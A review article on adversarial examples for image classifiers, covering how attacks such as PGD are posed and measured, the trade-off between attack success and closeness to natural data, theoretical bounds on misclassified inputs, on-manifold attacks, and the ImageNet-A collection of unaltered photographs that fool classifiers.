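# Attack success and realism in adversarial examples: the trade-off and how closeness to natural data is measured

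## Adversarial examples and three meanings of "close to natural"

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong but a person would still label correctly. Researchers usually make one by altering an ordinary photograph, but an unaltered photograph that the classifier gets wrong also counts. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since developed more than a hundred methods for producing such images. They still dispute whether adversarial examples can succeed while looking real and staying close to natural images, and whether attacks that also work on models the attacker has never had access to must be easier to notice.

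In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) take the usual view that success and invisibility often conflict, because stronger changes fool more models but are also easier to see. The conflict is less clear-cut than this suggests, because papers use "close to natural" to mean several properties, and an adversarial example can have one without another.

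### The attack problem

The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet had labelled correctly. The label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review that reprints the picture. The pattern changed each colour value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

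Such a small change can matter because a classifier adds up many weighted inputs. If an image has *n* values and their weights have average magnitude *m*, changing every value by ε in the direction that increases the sum will increase it by ε·*m*·*n*. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so with ε = 0.007 and an average weight magnitude of 0.01, the sum increases by more than 10. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less because its effects mostly cancel. Real networks are more complicated than one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

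The standard statement of the problem, as Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, write it, is:

maximise L(f(x′), y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, f the classifier and x′ the altered image. The loss L grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. The bound ε is the perturbation budget, and the double bars stand for a norm, which combines the pixel changes into one number.

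Two norms do most of the work. L∞ records the largest change to any single value, and L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. Take an image with only four grey values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising all four by 0.02 gives an L∞ distance of 0.02 and an L2 distance of 0.04. Raising just one of them by 0.04 gives 0.04 on both. At full size the two norms diverge sharply: moving all 150,528 values by 16/255 gives an L∞ distance of 0.063 and an L2 distance of about 24, while switching one value from 0 to 1 gives 1 on both. (A third measure, L0, simply counts the changed pixels.)

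The usual way to attack the problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail. It works as follows:

1. Start from the photograph, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss.
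3. Move every value a small fixed step in its direction.
4. Pull any value that has gone beyond ε back to the limit, and repeat from step 2.

Current research commonly uses ε = 16/255, a step size of 1.6/255 and ten rounds. A pixel that starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale can then end anywhere from 84 to 116. Goodfellow's panda example used a single step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack would do much better, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

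The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempted inputs that the model under attack misclassifies. An image that the model misclassifies without any change counts as a success, so a careful experiment starts with images that the model classifies correctly.

Success also depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has at most the model's outputs. Without even those, the attacker has to rely on transfer, which means computing the adversarial example on a surrogate model and submitting it to the target. Wang and colleagues ran an iterated gradient attack (PGD without the random start) on ResNet-50, a convolutional image network, and fooled it 99.6% of the time. The same images fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the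 time, and ViT, a transformer with a quite different design, only 7.5% of the time. The budget was the same for all three models, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which model it refers to.

### Near the source, unsuspicious, or probable

Nothing in the formula mentions how an image looks. The budget is a stand-in for that, and Mądry and colleagues were open about it: they wanted the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity, used an L∞ bound, and left richer notions to future research. Later writing often slides from "within ε" to "imperceptible" to "natural", as though these were one claim. They are three:

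- The input is close to its source image.
- A person who sees the input alone does not suspect any alteration.
- The input is probable under the data distribution.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) separates the two meanings that involve human judgment. In one of its games, the attacker receives an image and must return a version that people can't distinguish from the original. In another, the attacker may submit anything that a person would take for a real input. Only the first game needs an original to compare against.

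Probability concerns a population of images, not an observer. The data distribution gives the chance that each possible image would turn up if the process behind a dataset (the cameras, the people holding them, the websites, and whoever selected the pictures) ran forever. Nobody knows this distribution, and researchers only have samples from it. A related idea is the data manifold. Almost every possible grid of pixel values looks like static, so researchers assume that natural images occupy a thin, curved region with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A picture of a dog moves along that region as the dog turns its head, but adding grain that no camera produces moves the picture off it.

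An image can be close to natural in one sense but not in another. A photograph shifted by a few pixels looks ordinary on its own and is roughly as probable as the original, since the photographer could have aimed slightly to the left, but it is far from the original when measured pixel by pixel. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two small pictures that others had shifted and rotated, and found L2 distances of at least 15.83 (the maximum is 55.43) and L∞ distances of at least 0.87 (the maximum is 1). *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) scaled, rotated and shifted every test image in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs, and none stayed within the usual bounds.

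Such changes do fool classifiers. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, searched over shifts of up to 3 pixels and rotations of up to 30° and lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93% to 3%. Their images are less realistic than ones that are only shifted, because a 30° tilt is hard to miss and they filled the empty corners with black.

Recolouring separates the claims in another way. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, rotated the hue of every pixel by the same amount and adjusted the colour intensity, but left the brightness alone. Trying up to 1,000 such shifts per image, they cut a classifier's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. The object stays recognisable, but a purple frog looks odd. *ColorFool* (2019) describes a more careful method that recolours regions separately, guided by what people accept,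 since a wall can plausibly be almost any colour but a face or a sky cannot. Someone shown only the repainted wall has no reason to doubt it, though the change is obvious beside the original.

An image can also stay close to its source without being close to natural in any other sense. Sharif and colleagues altered about 4% of the pixels in images of handwritten digits, roughly as many as earlier attacks that measured closeness by the number of changed pixels, and people named the right digit only 3% of the time. Those images are not adversarial examples, since people no longer label them correctly.

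Genuine images can also look wrong, even though they belong to the distribution. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) points out that ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled web photographs, contains old pictures with low resolution, uneven lighting and artefacts that modern viewers may find odd.

The panda image is close to its source and nobody would suspect it, but Goodfellow and colleagues thought it was not probable. They wrote that classifiers fail at points "that do not have high probability in the data distribution". They offered this as an interpretation and did not estimate any probabilities.

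### Distances between distributions

Testing a claim like theirs requires comparing a population of natural images with a population of adversarial ones. Three measures are commonly used, and they can give very different results.

**Total variation** between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to the same event. The total variation between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is 0.1.

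**KL divergence** is the average, over draws from one distribution, of the logarithm of each draw's probability under that distribution divided by its probability under the other. From a fair coin to a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, it is about 0.02 (with natural logarithms). From a fair coin to a two-headed coin it is infinite, because the two-headed coin never lands tails. From the two-headed coin to the fair coin it is about 0.69.

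**Wasserstein distance** is the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into another. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) explains it as the work of moving piles of dirt, measured as the amount moved times the distance. If one source always produces a single grey pixel of value 0.50 and another always produces 0.51, the Wasserstein distance between them is 0.01.

The total variation for the grey pixel is 1, the maximum, and would still be 1 if the values were 0.500 and 0.501. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that this holds for any two distributions that each sit on a different single point, however close the points are. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives a similar example with two parallel lines a distance θ apart. For any θ above zero, total variation is 1 and KL divergence is infinite, while Wasserstein distance is θ,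 so it shrinks smoothly to zero as the lines move together. If natural images really lie on a thin manifold, total variation and KL divergence will normally behave this way for images too.

Suppose an attacker changes each pixel value in natural images by at most ε. Mapping each image to its altered version is one way of transporting the probability, and it moves it a distance of at most ε when distance means the largest pixel change. A small ε therefore guarantees a small Wasserstein distance of that kind, but it doesn't limit total variation or KL divergence. If a camera always wrote 0 in the last bit of some pixel and the attack always wrote 1, total variation would be 1, although no person could see the difference. The same adversarial images can therefore be far from natural ones by one measure and close by another.

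For a single image, even "probable" needs care. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, considers a program that simulates coin tosses with a tiny bias towards 1. The most probable output is a string of nothing but 1s, and anyone who saw it would suspect a bug. One common repair is to ask whether the probability is about what a random draw would have. That fails too: with a perfectly fair coin, 0000000000 and 1100010100 are exactly equally probable. What people seem to mean by a realistic image is a plausible sample, and Theis proposes to score it by

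U(x) = −log P(x) − K(x)

where P is the data distribution and K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A high score marks an unrealistic input. A long run of zeros scores high because its probability is tiny and yet a very short program prints it. No algorithm can compute K exactly, so the formula serves as a standard against which to judge practical measures.

### From bounded to unrestricted changes

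While attackers kept to small pixel changes, few authors felt obliged to prove that their images looked real, because the bound on those changes was supposed to ensure it. Reliance on the bound weakened for two reasons. First, defenders learned to train networks against bounded attacks with some success, but the protection was narrow. When Hosseini and Poovendran tried their colour shifts on a network that Mądry's group had trained to resist L∞ changes, its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. Second, Gilmer and colleagues argued that real attackers have little reason to limit themselves to small pixel changes. For example, people who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate it.

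Researchers began to study unrestricted adversarial examples, whose pixel changes have no fixed numerical bound. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image that clearly showed a bird or a bicycle. A slightly altered photograph keeps the label of its source, but an arbitrary image has no source, so human judges had to agree unanimously on what each one showed. The images had to be unambiguous but did not have to look natural. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a later contest that likewise allowed large, visible changes as long as people could still make out the content normally.

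Under Fazlija and colleagues' stricter standard for unrestricted attacks, people should rate the altered image as no more modified than the original, within a set tolerance. The standard is relative to the source data, so an attack on grainy photographs may produce grainy photographs. Unrestricted attacks have no norm bound, so researchers have to check separately whether the images look natural. Some use automatic scores such as FID, which compares sets of images, or LPIPS, which compares pairs, and some ask people. Fazlija and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that many papers had done neither. Their examples include Hosseini and Poovendran's paper, which describes its recoloured images as "smooth and natural-looking".

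## Theory: can misclassified inputs lie within the data distribution?

No classifier of photographs is perfect, so some misclassified inputs lie within the data distribution. But an attacker wants a high success rate and, usually, a mistake close to a chosen photograph. A short calculation shows what the attacker must give up for a high success rate. Whether mistakes lie close to a chosen photograph depends on the shape of the distribution, and theorists have so far proved that they do only for distributions simple enough to write down.

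### The statistical cost of success

Suppose a classifier misclassifies a natural image with probability *e* and an attacker's image with a higher probability *s*. The total variation between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, so the total variation between the natural and attacker's distributions is at least *s* − *e*. If the classifier errs on 10% of natural images and the attack succeeds 90% of the time, the total variation is at least 0.8. This argument assumes only that each image has one correct label.

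The same event sets a minimum for the KL divergence from the attacker's distribution to the natural one. Sorting images into two bins, "wrong" and "right", can only throw away information about where they came from. The divergence between the full distributions is therefore at least the divergence between the bins:

KL ≥ *s*·ln(*s*/*e*) + (1 − *s*)·ln((1 − *s*)/(1 − *e*))

An attacker can reach this minimum exactly by reweighting natural images. The attacker draws photographs from the natural distribution, keeps the classifier's mistakes more often than its correct answers until mistakes make up a share *s*, and changes nothing else. For *e* = 0.1, the figures are:

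| Success rate *s* | Least total variation | Least KL divergence (nats) | Weight on each natural mistake | Weight on each correctly classified image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.51 | × 5 | × 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.76 | × 9 | × 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.30 | × 10 | × 0 |

The minimum KL divergence rises as classifiers improve. When *e* is 0.01, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time has a KL divergence of at least 3.82 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), and one that always succeeds has a KL divergence of at least 4.61 nats. If an experimenter compares the attack only with images that the classifier gets right, *e* is zero and the KL divergence is infinite at any success rate above zero.

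Every image from the reweighting attacker is a genuine photograph, so a large value here doesn't mean that any single image looks odd. Researchers have collected photographs like these, which classifiers mislabel, into datasets. An observer without the correct labels might notice nothing, but one who has them could detect the attack by counting mistakes, since ten images would contain about nine instead of one.

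Making only small pixel changes doesn't reduce the total variation or KL divergence that an attack must produce, but it can keep the Wasserstein distance tiny, as with the grey pixel that moved from 0.50 to 0.51. If a classifier switches labels at 0.505, that move of 0.01 causes a misclassification every time.

To fool the classifier every time, an attacker must move each natural image at least as far as the nearest misclassified image. The smallest possible Wasserstein distance between the natural and adversarial distributions is therefore the average distance from a natural image to the nearest misclassified image. Several theorems put an upper limit on distances of this kind.

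### Images from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that natural images come from a generator, a function *g* that turns a list *z* of *d* random numbers into an image. The numbers are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Many image-generating networks of the time worked this way. The generator must also be smooth, so that a small change in *z* changes the image only slightly. In the simplest version of this assumption, a step of length *t* in *z* moves the image by at most *L*·*t*, for some constant *L*.

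They define the in-distribution robustness of an image as the distance to the nearest image that *g* can also produce and that the classifier labels differently. This is a fairly weak sense of "in-distribution", because the generator has to be able to produce the altered image but need not do so often.

Their main theorem holds for any classifier, however anyone built or trained it. If no class covers more than half of the images, then the share of images whose in-distribution robustness is at most η is at least

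1 − √(π/2)·exp(−(η/*L*)²/2)

For η = 2*L*, this comes to 0.83.

The reason is easiest to see with two equally common classes. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the border between them that stays as far as possible from most points in the space of *z* is a flat one through the centre. A point's distance from that border is the size of a single standard normal coordinate, which is below 2 about 95% of the time, however many other coordinates there are. The length of *z* is about √*d*, so a step of 2 is 20% of the typical length when *d* is 100, but only 2% when *d* is 10,000. If the generator roughly preserves these proportions, the same holds for the images.

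The theorem concerns changes of label under any way of labelling images, including the way people label them. It therefore doesn't guarantee that a changed image keeps its human label, as an adversarial example must. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that either small changes can fool people as well, or natural images don't come from a smooth generator with very many dimensions. A faint change rarely turns a cat into a dog for a human viewer, so the theorem's assumptions probably fail for photographs, or else *L* is large enough to make the limit loose.

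They trained generators with *d* = 100 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For CIFAR-10, the theorem implies that a quarter of images change label within 10% of a typical image's norm. The corresponding distances on three real networks were between 0.48% and 0.83%. For SVHN, the limit was 36% and the measured distances were about 3%. The real networks were about 11 to 21 times more fragile than the theorem requires, so most of their fragility must come from something else.

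The attack needed even smaller changes when it could leave the generator's range. These unconstrained changes were 20 to 30 times smaller than in-distribution ones on two ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, and about four times smaller on a network trained to resist attacks.

Another of their theorems shows that gaps this large come from the networks, not the data, and can be avoided by modifying the classifier. For each input, the modified classifier finds the nearest image that the generator can produce and returns the original classifier's label for that image. Suppose that an attacker moves a generated image *x* to *x*′ and the label changes. The generator image nearest to *x*′ is no further from *x*′ than *x* is, so its distance from *x* is at most twice the distance the attacker moved. The original classifier labels that image differently from *x*, so leaving the generator's range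 can shorten the attacker's move by at most a factor of two.

The paper also covers attacks that fool two classifiers at once. If the two disagree on at most a share δ of generated images, and no class covers more than ½ − δ of them, then at least

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−(η/*L*)²/2) − 2δ

of the images have a single change of size at most η that alters both labels. For classifiers that disagree on 5% of images, the guarantee at η = 2*L* drops from 83% to 73%. The size limit stays the same, so nothing here requires a shared change to be larger than one made for a single model. But this is a statement about existence. It gives an attacker who holds only a surrogate model no way of finding the shared change, and manifold theories of transfer have to explain why attackers so often find one anyway.

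Finally, Fawzi and colleagues consider a generator that only approximates the true distribution. If its distribution is within Wasserstein distance *w* of the true one, their limit on the average distance to a label change grows by no more than *w*, but the guarantee then covers only unconstrained changes. Their proof moves a real image to a nearby generated one, then across the decision boundary to another image the generator can make. A camera may never produce that last image, so for real photographs the theorem no longer guarantees that the altered image lies within the data distribution.

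### Two concentric spheres

One toy problem avoids these difficulties because its distribution is known exactly and the correct label can't change by accident. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which sphere a point belongs to. Moving a point along its own sphere doesn't change its correct label or how probable it is, so any mistake an attacker finds there is an adversarial example that lies exactly within the data distribution.

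Suppose that a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. The arrangement that keeps this 1% as far as possible from a typical point is a single cap around one pole, and its distance can be worked out as follows:

1. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a coordinate has a typical size of 1/√500, or about 0.045.
2. In so many dimensions, each coordinate very nearly follows a normal distribution, and the top 1% of a normal distribution begins 2.33 standard deviations above the mean.
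3. The cap therefore begins 2.33 × 0.045 ≈ 0.104 above the equator.
4. Most points lie close to the equator, so a typical point is about 0.10 radii from a mistake.

Any other arrangement of the misclassified 1% would be closer on average. This is counterintuitive because on an ordinary globe, a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches only about 11 degrees from the pole, and most places are far from it. In 500 dimensions, 0.10 is very short compared with the distance between two random points, about 1.41. Greater accuracy raises the limit slowly. By the same formula, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in ten million raises it from 0.10 to about 0.23.

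The example also shows that different measures of distance between distributions can give very different values. If an attacker moves every point on the inner sphere to the nearest misclassified point, each resulting point is as probable as any other on the sphere, but together they occupy only 1% of the sphere's surface. Their total variation distance from natural data is therefore at least 0.99, while their Wasserstein distance is only about 0.10.

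Gilmer and colleagues then trained networks on the task. They trained one with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million test points. They attacked it with a version of PGD that put the point back on its sphere after every step. The attack still found mistakes, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. They also trained 60 networks of three designs. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance to a mistake was close to the theoretical maximum for that rate, so these networks could not have increased the distance much without making fewer mistakes.

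Adversarial examples aren't inevitable even here. A simpler network, whose hidden units square their inputs, learned to separate the spheres perfectly with unlimited training data. When trained on only a million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but an attacker could still find points it misclassified. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack on the two-layer network found no mistakes, although it may have missed some.

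The theorem does not carry over directly to real images. A sphere varies equally in every direction, while images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, vary far more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues used this to construct a hypothetical set of mistakes that covered 1% of the MNIST data and lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary network that they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance to its mistakes was only 1.3. An accurate digit classifier could therefore, in principle, have mistakes much further from the data than this network's were.

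### Do ordinary attacks leave the manifold?

Nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs, so testing whether real attacks leave it requires a stand-in. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) began with a synthetic dataset whose manifold they knew, made up of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They attacked classifiers with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. For each adversarial image, they then searched for the closest version of the same letter in the same font. The search almost always led back to the original image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about the same as the size of the change, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

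They had no generating program for EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, so they treated the flat surface through each image's 50 nearest neighbours as the local manifold. The attacks again left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

The experiments show that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but the right angle doesn't show that attacks favour directions that lead away from it. These images have 784 pixels, and a random direction in 784 dimensions also makes nearly a right angle with a surface of 50 dimensions, since the part pointing away from the surface has about 97% of the full length.

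Stutz and colleagues also attacked within the manifold. For the letters, they adjusted the shift, rotation and other settings. For the natural datasets, they trained a VAE-GAN on each class, a network that compresses an image into a short code and turns codes back into images. The attack changed the code, and the network turned the result into an image. The attack also found misclassified images, though with considerably more difficulty, and the changes made visual sense, such as a handwritten 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar.

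When Stutz and colleagues gave the classifiers more training data, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often as the test error fell. The success rate of pixel attacks barely changed, except against networks trained on adversarial images. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake that lowers a test score. That fits the reweighting calculation, since an attacker who stays within the distribution can exploit only the mistakes the classifier already makes on natural inputs.

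In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) reported that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. In one method, which resembles the VAE-GAN attack, they gave a generator the correct class and ran PGD on its input code. They tested this on ordinary networks and on networks trained on images that PGD had altered (adversarial training). The table gives the networks' accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean a more successful attack.

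| Dataset | Ordinary network, pixel attack | Ordinary network, generator attack | Adversarially trained network, pixel attack | Adversarially trained network, generator attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.92% | 10.74% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.39% | 3.41% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | 0.00% | 0.26% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

On ordinary networks, the generator attack did better only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. Its large advantage was on networks trained to resist the pixel attack it was compared with. Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shifts also fooled such a network, but that is not evidence that images such as purple frogs lie on the data manifold. The budgets also differed, because the generator attack limited the change to its latent code but not the resulting change to the pixels.

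A second comparison by Xiao and colleagues is fairer, because both attacks had the same L2 limit. They computed the directions in which the training images of each class vary most and least, then confined one attack to the 500 directions with the most variation and the other to the 500 with the least. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 12% accuracy against the high-variation attack and 22% against the low-variation one, compared with about 5% when the attack could use any direction. The network was therefore somewhat more vulnerable along the directions in which real images vary most, but it was highly vulnerable to both restricted attacks.

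All these stand-ins can mislead. A generator sometimes makes unrealistic images, so an attack that searches its codes for inputs the classifier gets wrong may find these flawed images instead. One of the attacks by Stutz and colleagues produced a misshapen A that didn't belong to the true manifold, and most of their on-manifold images for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, were not very realistic. People also may not recognise the class that a generator was asked to produce.

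The high-variation directions avoid the generator's faults, but they span a flat space of 500 dimensions, and most points in it don't look like anything recognizable. An image can lie exactly on any of these approximations and still be off the real manifold. The experiments therefore show that misclassified images exist within the approximations, but not how often an attack on real photographs could succeed without leaving the data distribution.

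Even if we knew the data manifold exactly, we could not cleanly divide a classifier's weaknesses into on-manifold and off-manifold ones. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the data lie along a line segment and all have the same label. The decision boundary runs well above the segment, except at many narrow notches where its height drops to half the attack budget. An attacker finds no mistakes by moving along the segment, and none within budget by moving straight up from a typical point. However, a diagonal step within budget can reach a notch from every point. This remains true as the number of notches grows, even though the share of points with a mistake directly above them falls towards zero.

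### How much of image space a class occupies

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. They sampled it with a method similar to PGD that starts from noise, with each pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each step raises the log-probability that the network gives to the class, and the search stops when confidence passes 90%. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, but there is no perturbation budget.

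To estimate the dimension of the samples, they mainly used the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one principal direction. Equal variance in three directions gives a ratio of 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give about 1.4. They also used an estimate that compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. This estimate is too low when samples are too few, so they treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

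CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values. For a standard network with about 95% accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 for each class, and the nearest-neighbour estimate was at least 500. For natural images of a single class, the figures were about 10 and 20, respectively. On ImageNet, one class took up more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images. The sampled images looked like noise to a person. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, gave similarly high figures for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

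From this they propose an explanation of adversarial examples. The more dimensions a region has, the more of the surrounding space it fills, so a region with nearly every dimension should pass close to any image. They checked the reasoning on a toy model in which the class region is an ellipsoid with *d* dimensions inside a space of *D*. The squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is on average about

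(*D* − *d*)/6 + max(0, √(*d*/6) − *R*)²

where *R* is the ellipsoid's effective radius. With *D* = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for ellipsoids of low dimension to about 50 for those of full dimension.

The gap between 3,060 and 10 should be interpreted carefully because the two numbers describe different kinds of set. A network's confidence varies continuously, so any input above 90% is surrounded by a small neighbourhood of inputs that are also above 90%, and the region strictly has all 3,072 dimensions. The set of images a person would call a cat must also have all 3,072, since a cat photograph with very faint noise added in any direction still looks like a cat. Salvatore and colleagues represent this set with natural photographs of cats, which are a much smaller set. The sampling method also matters, because uniform noise already has a participation ratio near the maximum.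 If the search moves each noise image only a short way, the samples will keep that spread. The 3,060 figure does show that almost any noise image can easily be changed into one the network confidently classifies as a cat.

They then tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by robust accuracy, the share of test images they still classify correctly under a standard set of attacks (here with ε = 8/255). The networks ranged from 0% to more than 70%. Networks with higher robust accuracy had class regions that were lower-dimensional and further from random noise. Starting the search from natural images gave slightly shorter distances, which correlated strongly with the distances from noise. Even the most robust networks had participation ratios near 250, far above the 10 measured for natural images. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes,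 with ratios of roughly 80 to 140, the search turned noise into recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

The correlation across 18 networks between higher robust accuracy and smaller class regions doesn't show whether one causes the other. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes, which could produce both effects independently. The two measurements also overlap, because the sampling procedure is a gradient attack that starts from noise. The search takes longer on a network that resists gradient attacks, and this leaves more visible structure in the samples. The result fits the view that robustness requires smaller class regions. A direct test would shrink those regions without adversarial training and check whether robustness improved, but none of the 18 networks was trained with that aim.

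Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) offer a rival explanation in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They argue that training first pulls the decision boundary close to the thin manifold of natural images, then bends it into shallow dimples around the training examples. An attacker can then cross the boundary just by moving slightly off the manifold. In their experiments, attacks confined to an approximate manifold had to move the image 3.6 to 6.2 times as far as unconstrained ones. But attacks had many more directions to choose from off the manifold than along it, and the unconstrained attacks were more perpendicular to the manifold than random directions only on CIFAR-10.

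In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose superposition as a cause of adversarial examples. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Natural inputs activate few features at once, so interference between them stays small, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features together. In toy models, increasing the overlap generally made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In the image network ResNet-18, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and they had to infer the overlap from how well a second network could reconstruct ResNet-18's internal activity.

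## Evidence from unaltered photographs and everyday image changes

If a classifier mislabels an unaltered photograph, the photograph's realism isn't in doubt, because no attack has changed it. The open questions are how common such photographs are and how useful they are to an attacker.

### ImageNet-A

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built the best-known collection, ImageNet-A, by downloading photographs and discarding those that a reference model recognised:

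1. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and left out ones that overlap, so that any mistake would be a bad one, like taking a Persian cat for a candle.
2. They downloaded pictures of each class from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, relying on the labels and tags that users had supplied.
3. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture. If either version got any crop right, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, they deleted the picture.
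4. They allowed each confusion (Persian cat and lynx was a very common one) at most 15 times.
5. They went through the remaining pictures by hand and kept clear ones that showed a single class.

The researchers started with 81,413 pictures of dragonflies. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, and the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452. They selected 80 of these by hand, though they thought hundreds more would have qualified. The finished collection has 7,500 images across all classes.

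Ordinary classifiers of the time scored 90% or more on normal ImageNet photographs of these 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2%. AlexNet, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, which were not used in the filtering, also scored about 2%. DeiT-base, a transformer, scored highest at 28.2%. Adversarial training did not help, and a network trained that way scored 1.7%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their own graduate students were about 90% accurate.

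Images that fool unseen models don't have to look altered. These photographs fooled DeiT-base 72% of the time, whereas the bounded pixel attack described earlier transferred from ResNet-50 to a transformer only 7.5% of the time. The comparison favors the photographs, because Hendrycks and colleagues picked them from a huge pool, while the pixel attack was applied to a given set of images.

Many of the mistakes seem to come from colour, texture or background. The networks associated wood with nails, for example, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Natural movement can be enough to change the predicted class. As an alligator swam, the prediction changed from frame to frame, and classifiers labelled other pictures of it "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

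ImageNet-A is no longer hard for the best models. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tested 103 public classifiers on a random sample of 600 of its images. The best scored 91.5%, about the same as the graduate students, and ResNet-50 came last. An attacker who submitted ImageNet-A images to the best model would succeed less than 10% of the time. To do better, the attacker would have to search a new set of photographs for ones that this model misclassifies.

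### What the filter does to the collection

Every picture in ImageNet-A is natural, but the collection is far from a random sample. Selecting images that classifiers get wrong gives natural errors more weight, which increases the collection's KL divergence from natural data. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the shift with FID, which was 0.99 between ImageNet's own validation and test sets and about 50 between ImageNet-A and either set. Some of that gap must come from the change of websites and the selection by hand. Separating these effects would require an unfiltered sample from the same websites.

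Guo came closer to isolating the filter by applying a simplified version of it to 10,000 ordinary ImageNet validation images from the same 200 classes. Only 2.3% passed. Among the correctly labelled ones, the object typically filled 21% of the frame, compared with 44% for all images of those classes. One photograph of a small object would not look suspicious, but a long run of them might.

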